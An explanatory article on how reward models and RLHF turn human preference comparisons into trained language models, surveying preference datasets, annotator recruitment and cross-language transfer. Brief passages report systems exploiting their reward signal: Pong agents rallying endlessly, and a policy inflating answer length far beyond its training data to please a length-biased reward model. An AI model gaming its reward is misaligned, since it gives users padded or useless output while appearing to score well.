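# Reward models: how human preferences train language models, and whether English preferences carry over to other languages

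## From human judgements to a trained language model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers fit the reward model to give higher scores to the kind of answer people marked. Developers then use the scores to train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system makes an attempt, receives a number as a reward, and shifts towards whatever earned higher numbers.

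Most of the judgements have come from people reading English, while people all over the world use the resulting language models in their own languages. This mismatch raises a technical problem and a human one, which are easy to confuse. To distinguish them, one has to know how the judgements are used in making a language model.

### Predicting text and imitating answers

In pretraining, the first phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. Nothing in this phase rewards the model for being useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then ran on through the governor of Florida,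 a law on internet gambling, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. This was not a malfunction, since web pages do run on like that. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In its simplest form, people write prompts with good answers, and the model continues to predict the next token, now in these requests and replies. This is enough to make a text predictor answer questions. However, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that the training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym. The model also imitates poor examples along with good ones, and it never sees a bad answer marked as bad.

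### Why comparisons

Developers can score a model's arithmetic answers against a written rule. Nobody has such a rule for advice to a frightened person, but most people can read two pieces of advice and tell which is better.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed a training method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily specify it. Their motivating example was a robot that has to scramble an egg. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough definition tends to produce behaviour that meets the definition but isn't what the programmer wanted. They tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games, showing people two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asking which was better. They used comparisons instead of scores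 because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently. Comparisons also worked better for training in the robotics tasks, but in the Atari games neither comparisons nor scores were consistently better.

A person cannot watch the thousands of hours of practice that such a system needs, so Christiano and colleagues trained a model to predict which clip a person would prefer, and used its predictions to train the system. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and people judged less than 1% of what the system did. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which a reward would be hard to write by hand, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

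The same experiments revealed a problem that still affects the method. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the learned score captured only part of what people wanted. In the table-tennis game Pong, some systems learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the method to written summaries. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of English posts on the forum site Reddit, fitted a reward model to them, and trained a language model to score well on it. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the ones the posters had written themselves in 61% of cases. For a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate examples, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from length, since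 the models had learned to write longer summaries, but controlling for length reduced it by only about five percentage points. The models' summaries of news articles were also almost as good as the reference summaries, even though the models had not been trained on news, so what they had learned from judgements on one kind of English text was useful for another.

### The three stages on one prompt

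Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from one task to instructions of all kinds. In training their model, InstructGPT, they established the three-stage recipe that textbooks still teach. An example from Lambert's book illustrates the recipe. A user writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One possible answer bluntly says that they'll be fine and should practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer answer acknowledges that the situation is stressful, suggests doing one quick run-through and choosing the one or two points that matter most, and then tells the user to rest.

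Annotators, who are paid to write and judge answers, write good replies to a set of prompts, and developers fine-tune a pretrained model on these examples. InstructGPT's set contained about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model reliably replies to the user instead of continuing the user's sentence, but its reply might be blunt or warm.

**The reward model.** The fine-tuned model now writes several answers to the same prompt, and an annotator ranks them. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. If the annotator ranks the warm answer above the blunt one, the prompt, the "chosen" answer and the "rejected" answer together make a preference pair. The reward model is a language model altered to output a single number instead of a next word. Training on the pair raises the warm answer's score relative to the blunt one's, using the Bradley-Terry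 model, a formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability of being preferred. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for this stage.

**Reinforcement learning.** The language model being trained is now called the policy, because it defines a probability for every possible answer to a prompt. It receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. An added term, the KL penalty, keeps the policy close to the model it started from. The 31,000 prompts used in this stage had no human labels, so the reward model alone judged the answers. If it has learned from pairs like the one above to score reassuring answers higher in general, the policy will also become more reassuring on prompts about, for example, a driving test or a job interview. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the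 updated policy's answers and repeat the last two stages.

Fine-tuning on examples, the first stage, adjusts the model token by token towards a particular text, whereas RLHF, the third stage, works on the whole response, as Lambert puts it, and teaches the model what a better response looks like and which kinds to avoid.

Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the pretrained model it was built from, 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Yet the reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

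RLHF is now one part of post-training, the developers' term for everything they do to a model after pretraining. Lambert also includes fine-tuning on examples and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Human preferences are still needed for qualities that a program can't check, such as tone, tact, how much to explain and how to refuse a request. These probably vary much more between language communities than correct answers in mathematics do.

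### Languages other than English

InstructGPT's fine-tuning data were over 96% English, but Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could follow instructions in other languages. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. InstructGPT also often replied in English to prompts in other languages. The team hand-picked these examples and did not measure how often either behaviour occurred.

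Pretraining is the most likely reason it worked at all. Developers pretrain most large models on text in many languages at once, and some of what a model learns in one language helps it in others. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) tested how much languages help or hinder one another by training models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on mixtures of up to 400 languages. With the total amount of text fixed, prediction in the other languages held steady until English made up about 40% of the mixture, then got worse. When the researchers kept the amount of non-English text constant and added English on top, even a 60% share of English did no harm. English also helped languages outside its own family. It helped Slavic languages about as much as Russian did, although Russian was slightly better when the helper language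 took up 60% or more of the text and left very little for the others. These models are small by current standards, but the results suggest that models do worse in a language more because they see too little text in it than because they see too much English.

Many languages have that shortage. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) sorts languages by how much digital text exists and how well leading models handle them. It classes English, Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese as high-resource, and Korean, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish as mid-resource. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, including Guarani and Chichewa, are low-resource, with very little or no text. Nearly half of web content is in English, according to the paper, although only about 5% of people speak it as a first language.

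English's share of the web depends on whether one counts websites or web pages. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, while *www state of multilingualism*, from the internet language observatory OBDILCI, puts it at about 20% of web pages, barely ahead of Chinese.

English is less dominant among users than in the text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who mainly use another language made up more than half of ChatGPT's active users in June 2026, with Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic the most common. The figure covers adults on individual plans, not company accounts, and classifies each person by the language they use most in their messages. Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026) reports that Microsoft attributes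 part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to better performance in Asian languages. South Korea, Thailand and Japan had the largest increases in the region.

Speakers of low-resource languages seem to use AI less than their incomes and internet access would predict. Misra and colleagues at Microsoft compared countries and estimated that the share of people using AI is about 20% lower where a low-resource language dominates, after allowing for wealth, electricity, internet access and age. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 4% to 38%, and they could not rule out a gap of zero with two of the four statistical methods they tried. They also count Indonesia as a low-resource country, although they class Indonesian as a mid-resource language. Some gap is still plausible, since a tool that handles a language badly is less useful to its speakers.

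### Two questions

A developer might want to use a reward model fitted to English judgements to train a model that will answer Koreans in Korean. To test whether the reward model can recognise, in Korean, the answer that English-speaking annotators would have preferred, a researcher can translate English preference pairs into Korean, keep the original labels, and check whether the reward model still ranks the chosen answer first. Researchers would have to ask Korean speakers whether they prefer that answer too, because the labels on the translated pairs still record what English speakers chose.

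Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their annotators' preferences held for other people. They divided the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The drop was small, but all five groups came from the same mostly English-speaking team and worked from the same instructions. The researchers also wrote that no system can be "aligned to everyone's preferences at once".

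Refusals are a case in which the two answers could differ. *Expressing refusals in Korean and in American English* (2004), a study in the linguistics journal *Multilingua*, found differences large enough that Koreans who carry their own habits of refusing into English risk "pragmatic failure", in which the listener understands the words but misreads the intention. The study concerns how people refuse each other, and people may want something else from a machine. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models decline requests, 90% of refusals were explicit, and none of the models hedged. Language does seem to affect a model's manner in at least one setting. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), models bargaining with each other softened their rejections and counter-offers notably more often in Korean than in English. This does not show whether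 Korean readers would want more softening or less.

Suppose a user asks for a letter telling their employer about an illness they do not have. One reply plainly refuses to write a false letter. The other sympathises with the need for a day off, explains the difficulty and offers to draft an honest request. English-speaking annotators choose the plain reply for its clarity, and a reward model fitted to their choices also ranks it first in Korean. The reward model has then worked as trained. If Korean readers agree with the annotators, the developer has saved the cost of collecting Korean judgements. If they find the plain reply rude, training will push the Korean answers towards the kind they like less, and will do so more reliably the better the reward model processes Korean.

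## Who gives the judgements, and in which languages

A reward model learns the preferences of a specific group of annotators whom somebody recruited, tested and instructed. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) list eight earlier public datasets of preference judgements on general questions, and only one of them, OpenAssistant, covers any language besides English. Their own dataset, collected at the chip maker NVIDIA, covers English and 13 other languages. They also describe the steps between hiring an annotator and storing a label, several of which affect what a "preference" in Korean or Chinese means.

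### From recruitment to a stored label

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. In a screening test, Ouyang and colleagues checked whether candidates ranked model answers as they did and flagged the same texts as sensitive, looking for roughly 75% agreement on both. This made people with a very different idea of a good answer less likely to be hired. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions about doubtful cases in a shared chat room, and they acknowledge that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences.

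Most of these contractors lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. A small share of the prompts covered at least 20 languages other than English. Contractors sometimes put simple prompts through a translation service, so some of the non-English labels came from people who did not speak the language. To save money, the team usually had one contractor judge each comparison. When two contractors judged the same pair, they agreed about 73% of the time.

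HelpSteer3-Preference involved far more people, over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI recruited the annotators for the English material, which covers general questions, science and programming. The translation company Translated recruited fluent speakers of the other languages. The prompts came from people's real conversations with chatbots, and two of 17 language models answered each prompt.

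Wang and colleagues filtered out unsafe requests before annotators saw the pairs. In the guidelines, they told annotators to skip any that remained, along with requests for medical, legal or financial advice. Annotators would probably have skipped the letter to an employer about an invented illness, as a request for help with something unethical. The dataset may therefore contain few of the refusals that language communities could judge differently.

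Three to five annotators then judged each pair independently, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They could also reject both answers. The guidelines ranked overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Length was supposed to matter only when the answers were otherwise equal, in which case annotators should slightly prefer the shorter one. The labels therefore reflect these rules as well as the annotators' personal reactions.

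Annotators had to mark down answers in the wrong language, but under the guidelines it was "reasonable to assume the user is fluent in English". An English answer to a Chinese prompt loses two points on the five-point clarity scale and a Japanese answer loses four, although both are equally useless to a Chinese user who reads neither language.

Annotators also had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words of English, whatever the language of the prompt. In effect, this excluded people who can judge Korean prose but can't write English. The reasons given for multilingual judgements averaged 144 characters, compared with 223 to 247 in the English parts.

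The last step turned several judgements into one label. The team discarded any pair that at least one annotator had rejected entirely. For each remaining pair, it kept the three judgements that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. The label is the rounded average of the three. Pairs that average zero are in the public release, but the team did not use them to train reward models.

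Suppose five Koreans compare a plain refusal with a softer one. Three prefer the plain refusal and score the pair −2, while two prefer the softer one and score it +2. The procedure keeps the three identical judgements and stores "plain refusal better", as if the annotators had been unanimous. If there are only four annotators and they split evenly, any three scores span four points, and the procedure discards the pair. Wang and colleagues reason that large disagreement signals an overly subjective task or annotators who missed something. The filter is a sensible way to remove careless work, but it can also remove real differences in taste, because they produce the same pattern of scores.

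### Volunteers, voters and native speakers

Public datasets before HelpSteer3 relied on less selective recruitment. HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2022, contains crowd-workers' judgements of English conversations only. OpenAssistant followed a year later as an open project in which volunteers wrote prompts and answers and ranked the answers, earning points and places on a leaderboard. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, attribute the large amount of Spanish to prominent figures in Spanish-language machine learning who publicised the project. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% were men and the median age was 26. A few very active people supplied much of the data, so the count of 35 languages is little indication of how many speakers of each took part.

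OpenAssistant also differs from the usual method because its volunteers ranked answers written by people. The reward model trained on these rankings then had to score answers written by a language model. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this mismatch is partly why reinforcement learning improved the project's models on some tests but not on others.

Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, gets its judgements from visitors. A visitor types a prompt, reads the answers of two anonymous models and votes for one, for a tie, or against both. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes, the voters wrote the prompts themselves. They know what they wanted, whereas a hired annotator has to guess what a stranger meant. But nobody screens the voters or tells them what should count as better.

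LMArena (2025), the organisation behind the site, released about 140,000 of these conversations from April to July 2025. The main fields it lists describe the conversation and the vote but not the voter, so a researcher cannot tell a native speaker of Polish from someone practising it. There are also fewer voters than votes, because after each vote the site draws two new models and lets the visitor continue. About 30% of the votes come from these later rounds, and one session produced 118 votes.

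Polish has twice the share that Chinese has in this release, because the shares reflect who visits the site rather than how many people speak each language. Many of the other languages barely appear. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, selected 20,440 Arena votes in 72 languages to train a reward model. The 21 languages in the three lowest resource classes had 33 votes between them. The full release contains more, since the selection removed many votes that were too easy or that an AI judge got wrong. Still, one of the 72 languages was Klingon, and a count of languages is clearly a poor measure of coverage.

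The French government built a similar site for French. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 250,000 votes since October 2024, all from unpaid members of the public. HelpSteer3, by comparison, has about 800 French samples. However, schools and universities use the site heavily, and nearly a third of the prompts concern science or education. Many of the models, including all the proprietary ones, also have licences that forbid developers to train on their answers, which limits how much the votes can contribute to a new reward model.

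IndoPref is much smaller and more controlled. For *INDOPREF*, Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) collected 522 prompts from native speakers of Indonesian, who wrote many from scratch and adapted others from educational material. Five language models answered each prompt. Two groups of native annotators rated every answer from 1 to 5 for relevance and for fluency, and picked the one they liked best overall. The team converted the results into 4,099 preference pairs.

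The two groups agreed closely. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency. But these figures measure agreement on ratings, not on which answer was the favourite, so they don't show that Indonesians like the same answers. Wiyono and colleagues also caution that they had few annotators, from a narrow range of backgrounds.

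| Dataset | Languages | Who judged | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | At least 96% English | About 40 screened contractors | Ouyang and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF (2022) | English only | Crowd-workers | Wang and colleagues |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | 35, mainly English and Spanish | Volunteers, from a pool of over 13,500 | Kilcher and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 80% English, 20% in 13 other languages | Over 6,400 annotators from two vendors | Wang and colleagues |
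| Arena, 140,000-vote release (2025) | 126; 52% English, 10% Polish, 7% Russian, 5% Chinese | Visitors to the site | Anugraha and colleagues |
| compar:IA (since 2024) | 89% French | Visitors to the site | Termignon and colleagues |
| IndoPref (2025) | Indonesian only | Two groups of native speakers | Wiyono and colleagues |

### Why the multilingual judgements looked different

Of the 40,476 samples in HelpSteer3-Preference, 8,063 are in languages other than English. Chinese makes up 30.2% of these, and Korean, French and Spanish about 10% each. The rest are in Japanese, German, Russian, Portuguese, Italian, Vietnamese, Dutch, Polish and Indonesian, which has only about 170 samples. There is no Arabic, Hindi or Turkish. The dataset has no programming questions in languages other than English, because the team collected the programming and non-English samples separately.

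The English part reflects the preferences of people in several countries. Of the annotators who judged general questions, 57% were in the United States and 17% in Britain. For programming, the largest groups were in the United States (25%), India (20%) and Egypt (15%). A reward model trained on "English preferences" may have learned a good deal about code from people whose first language is not English.

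Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement here is the squared distance between two annotators' ratings, so a gap of two steps counts four times as much as a gap of one. Kappa was 0.857 for the multilingual part and between 0.894 and 0.897 for the three English parts. These values are high partly because the team had removed outlying judgements and the pairs with the most disagreement. They cannot be compared with InstructGPT's 73%, which is simple percentage agreement on unfiltered pairs.

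The multilingual kappa may be lower because the ratings were closer together, rather than because the annotators disagreed more. Multilingual judgements clustered around the middle of the scale, with many answers only "slightly better", whereas the English judgements had peaks at "better" on either side. When ratings are close together, chance produces less disagreement, so the same observed disagreement gives a lower kappa. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that two annotators were about as far apart on a multilingual pair as on a general English one.

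It is harder to say why the multilingual judgements were more hedged. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts than Translated's annotators gave. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier. These came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from before April 2023, when users may have expected less of chatbots in their own languages. The general and science prompts came from a newer collection.

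The rest of the data supports both explanations. An earlier NVIDIA dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, is entirely English and used ShareGPT prompts, and its judgements also cluster in the middle of the scale. Annotators therefore hedge in English too, and the prompts may be the reason. But the programming prompts in HelpSteer3 also came from ShareGPT, and Scale AI's annotators gave strong judgements on those. This suggests that the vendor mattered, unless code is easier to judge decisively. Speakers of some languages may also be more reluctant to use the ends of a scale.

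No statistical adjustment can separate these causes, because no two groups of annotators in the dataset have the same vendor and source of prompts and differ only in language. To separate them, one vendor would have to give the same prompts and instructions to English and Korean speakers. The Community Alignment and CARE datasets are designed for comparing communities.

### Two reward models from one dataset

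The same difficulty affects an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English parts and another on the multilingual part. Both started from Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The team tested them on RM-Bench, an English benchmark, instead of the older RewardBench because the best reward models already scored above 95% on RewardBench. RM-Bench pairs correct answers with wrong ones, and each answer has a concise version, a longer version, and a longer version with headings, bold type and lists. The second test, JudgeBench, requires the correct answer to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

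| Test | English-trained | Multilingual-trained |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| Correct answer is longer or more formatted | 92.1% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answer is longer or more formatted | 71.1% | 80.0% |
| Both answers concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Correct answer concise, wrong answer longer | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| JudgeBench, overall | 73.7% | 69.4% |

The multilingual reward model, which had seen no English preference pairs, scored higher than the English-trained model on an English test. The two did equally well when both answers were concise, so the multilingual model was no better at recognising a correct answer. But when the wrong answer was longer, the English-trained model's score fell by almost 25 percentage points, while the multilingual model's fell by only about six.

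The training data are a likely reason. In the multilingual part, preferred answers were on average 3.6% longer than rejected ones, while in the English parts they were between 8.7% and 19.4% longer. A reward model trained on the English parts could therefore learn to treat length as a sign of quality. It is harder to explain why the multilingual model was less swayed by formatting, because its annotators' preferred answers had more headings and bold type than the rejected ones, by a wider margin than the English annotators' did.

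This result is about style in two collections of judgements, and it doesn't show that speakers of other languages give better feedback. English pairs with less difference in length might have had the same effect. A reward model trained on all the parts did worse than either of the separate models on both tests, scoring 78.5% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench.

Wang and colleagues then used each reward model to train a policy, again starting from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the ranking reversed. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts where another language model judges the answers, the original model scored 62.4. Training with the English reward model raised the score to 87.0, but the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8. The order was the same on two other benchmarks.

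But the policies differed in more than their reward models. Each was trained on the prompts from its own reward model's dataset, so one used English prompts and the other used prompts in 13 other languages. The English policy was best after 430 steps. The multilingual policy was best after 90, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) two and a half times as high. When the team tried that higher rate with the English reward model, training collapsed after about 140 steps.

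The English policy's answers on Arena Hard also grew from about 3,000 characters to more than 10,000, while the multilingual policy's stayed at about 2,900. Asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text, the English policy added a guide to the notation, an explanation of its choices, a list of software and tips for composing. The multilingual policy gave the tune and a short explanation. Wang and colleagues argue that beginners may welcome the extra material and that others can skip it. They also write that reinforcement learning exploited the reward model's preference for length and pushed length well beyond anything in the training pairs. Some of the gain on Arena Hard may therefore reflect the automatic judge's own preference for long, structured answers.

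None of the three benchmarks tests how either policy answers in Korean or Chinese, so a developer cannot use the experiment to choose a reward model for Korean users. The experiment does show that a reward model's test score does not reliably predict how well the resulting policy will perform.

### Translated pairs and AI-written labels

Human judgements are expensive. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) cites an outside estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for one model, Llama 2. Most developers can't afford to repeat this in dozens of languages, and there are two common ways to avoid it.

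Developers can translate English preference pairs by machine and keep the labels. This costs little, covers many languages at once and gives every language the same questions, which helps comparisons. But the questions still come from English speakers, and translation can change the quality that decided the label. A translator who puts the blunt and the warm reply about the presentation into Korean has to choose a level of politeness for each, a choice that English doesn't require. If both come out equally polite, the pair keeps its label even though part of the difference that the annotator judged is lost.

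Wiyono and colleagues reject translated data for Indonesian on similar grounds. They argue that it brings cultural mismatches and unnatural wording, and they cite earlier research in which these flaws made models worse. They did not compare a translated Indonesian dataset with their own, so IndoPref alone does not show how much worse a reward model becomes when it is trained on translated data.

A language model can judge instead of people. Two English datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the annotator. Wang and colleagues accept that GPT-4's labels were better than poor human work, but list several drawbacks. GPT-4 picked the better answer only 86.0% of the time on RewardBench, below the best reward models trained on human judgements. It favours its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it, and OpenAI's terms restrict some commercial uses of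 the labels.

AI labels have a further weakness in languages other than English, because the AI judge's standard for a good answer probably also comes mostly from English feedback. If a Korean reader would judge an answer's tone differently, the AI label does not show it.

Anugraha and colleagues combined human labels with AI-written reasons. They began with more than three million examples from existing datasets, including Arena votes and HelpSteer3. GPT-4.1 wrote judging criteria for datasets that had none and translated the criteria into each example's language. GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, then judged each example three times, once with the criteria and its reasoning in English, once with only the criteria translated, and once with both in the example's language. The team kept only examples where all three verdicts matched the existing label, removed those that were easy for a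 smaller model, and selected 100,000 for training.

No team of annotators could have written explanations in 72 languages at that price. But the matching step has a drawback similar to that of HelpSteer3's filter. It removed examples where human voters preferred one answer and GPT-OSS-120B consistently chose the other, whether the voters had been careless or had a taste that the model's choices did not reflect.

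### What laboratories have disclosed

NVIDIA has published the languages, vendors, instructions and annotators' countries for HelpSteer3-Preference, along with the judgements themselves. This account is unusually full, but it is for one public dataset and may not cover all the feedback NVIDIA used to train its own models.

Companies that run popular chatbots probably collect far more feedback in far more languages. Termignon and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that smaller companies, universities and public bodies generally can't access such data. They add that French makes up a very small share of the pretraining text for major open models whose developers have published details, and a similarly small share of the data used in later stages, including preference training. Their only figure, 0.16% for Llama 2, is for pretraining and dates from 2023.

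Job advertisements are a more indirect source. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, directly or through vendors, even though they had the strongest AI judges. The companies evidently thought human judgements were worth paying for, but we can't tell from the advertisements how many of those judgements were in languages other than English.

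## How a reward model learns a score from comparisons

A preference pair records which of two answers somebody preferred, but no scores. To get scores from pairs, developers assume that every answer has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people choose the higher-scoring answer. The usual formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Elo ratings in chess use an equivalent formula to score players from the results of their games.

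### The formula and the loss

Let r(x, y) be the score that a reward model gives to answer y on prompt x. The chosen answer is y_w, for "winner", and the rejected one is y_l, for "loser". Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator picks y_w is

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

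Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction fits the label. Here it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability above:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is close to zero when the reward model gives the annotator's choice a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Developers adjust the reward model's parameters to minimize the average loss over all the pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this amounts to a classification task with two possible outcomes.

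In the example of the user panicking about a presentation, the annotator chose the warm reply over the blunt one. If the reward model scores the warm reply 1.2 and the blunt one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. Raising the warm reply's score by a tiny amount reduces the loss by 0.31 times that amount, and so does lowering the blunt reply's score by the same amount. Training therefore pushes the warm reply's score up and the blunt reply's score down equally. If training could change the scores directly, with a step size of 0.5, they would become about 1.36 and 0.25, and the probability would rise to 0.75.

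Now suppose the annotator chose the blunt reply. The reward model had given that outcome a probability of 0.31, so the loss is 1.17, and the push is 0.69 in the opposite direction, more than twice as strong. The strength of the push always equals the probability that the model gave to the outcome that didn't happen. When the model is 98% confident, a label that agrees with its prediction changes almost nothing, while one that disagrees has close to the maximum effect. This makes training efficient when the labels are right, but a careless label does the most damage on a pair that the model had confidently ranked correctly.

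The basic loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used a scaled version, which gives more weight to pairs with a stronger preference.

### From language model to scorer

A chess federation can estimate a separate rating for each player because players meet many opponents. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that the same is true of the chatbots on Arena, where 130 models had taken part in an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each. But in a preference dataset, an answer typically appears in only one comparison, and the reward model later has to score answers that were never compared. It therefore has to compute the score from the text.

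This is why developers build reward models from pretrained language models. As a language model reads a prompt and an answer, it computes a hidden state at each token, a list of thousands of numbers that represents the text so far. Normally a final layer converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace that layer with one that returns a single number, in the simplest case by multiplying each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight and adding up the results:

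r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Here h is the hidden state and u is the list of weights. Wang and colleagues use the hidden state at the token that marks the end of the answer, when the model has processed all of it. Training usually adjusts both u and the underlying language model.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how training on one pair affects the score of some other answer. They simplified the problem by letting only u change. With a step size of η, and p for the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice, the result is

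change in the other answer's score = η × (1 − p) × h_other · (h_w − h_l)

Training on one comparison also raises another answer's score if that answer's hidden state is more closely aligned with the chosen answer's than with the rejected one's, even if the answers share no words. If the pretrained model represents warmth in Korean much as it does in English, training on an English pair that favors a warm answer about a presentation can raise the score of a warm Korean reply about a driving test. Otherwise, the English pair may leave the Korean reply's score unchanged or move it in the wrong direction.

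Pretraining thus supplies the distinctions that a reward model can draw, and the preference pairs teach it which of them make an answer better. But pretraining also gives the model biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When they scored answers to a question asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of such questions, those built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships.

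Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on identical pairs. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and that still did not bring models built on Alibaba's Qwen into line with the other two. The models were small and the test used one-word answers, so the threshold may differ for ordinary replies. Still, HelpSteer3-Preference has only about 8,000 non-English samples in total, and many of the apparent values of a reward model trained on so few may come from the company that pretrained its base model.

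Preference training can also change the representations it relies on. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on the same preference pairs in English and machine-translated into four other languages, then compared the models' hidden states for the same passages across the five languages. Training on English changed the base model's representations least, while training on Korean made hidden states most alike across languages. The researchers interpret this similarity as a loss of useful detail.

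### Scores on different prompts

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it leaves something undetermined. Take any function f of the prompt alone and add it to every score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

For any pair, the new difference is

r′(x, y_w) − r′(x, y_l) = r(x, y_w) + f(x) − r(x, y_l) − f(x) = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

The added term cancels, so every probability and every loss stays the same. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a general property of the Bradley-Terry model. In the example, scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the label exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.4.

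The comparisons therefore don't determine whether a score of 3 means the same thing on two different prompts. It might go to an excellent answer on one prompt and a poor answer on another. The general level of a trained reward model's scores on a given prompt comes from the base model and the course of training, not from annotators' decisions. Developers sometimes shift the scores to average zero on every prompt, which makes training steadier but can't show whether the answers to one prompt were better than the answers to another.

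Adding a term f(x) that depends only on the prompt does not change which answer to that prompt scores highest. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it also leaves the best policy unchanged in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It does affect comparisons of scores across prompts, such as when a developer keeps only the training examples that score above 2. A Korean translation of an English prompt is a different prompt, so ordinary preference pairs do nothing to prevent score offsets, which are systematic differences in the scores for the same content in different languages.

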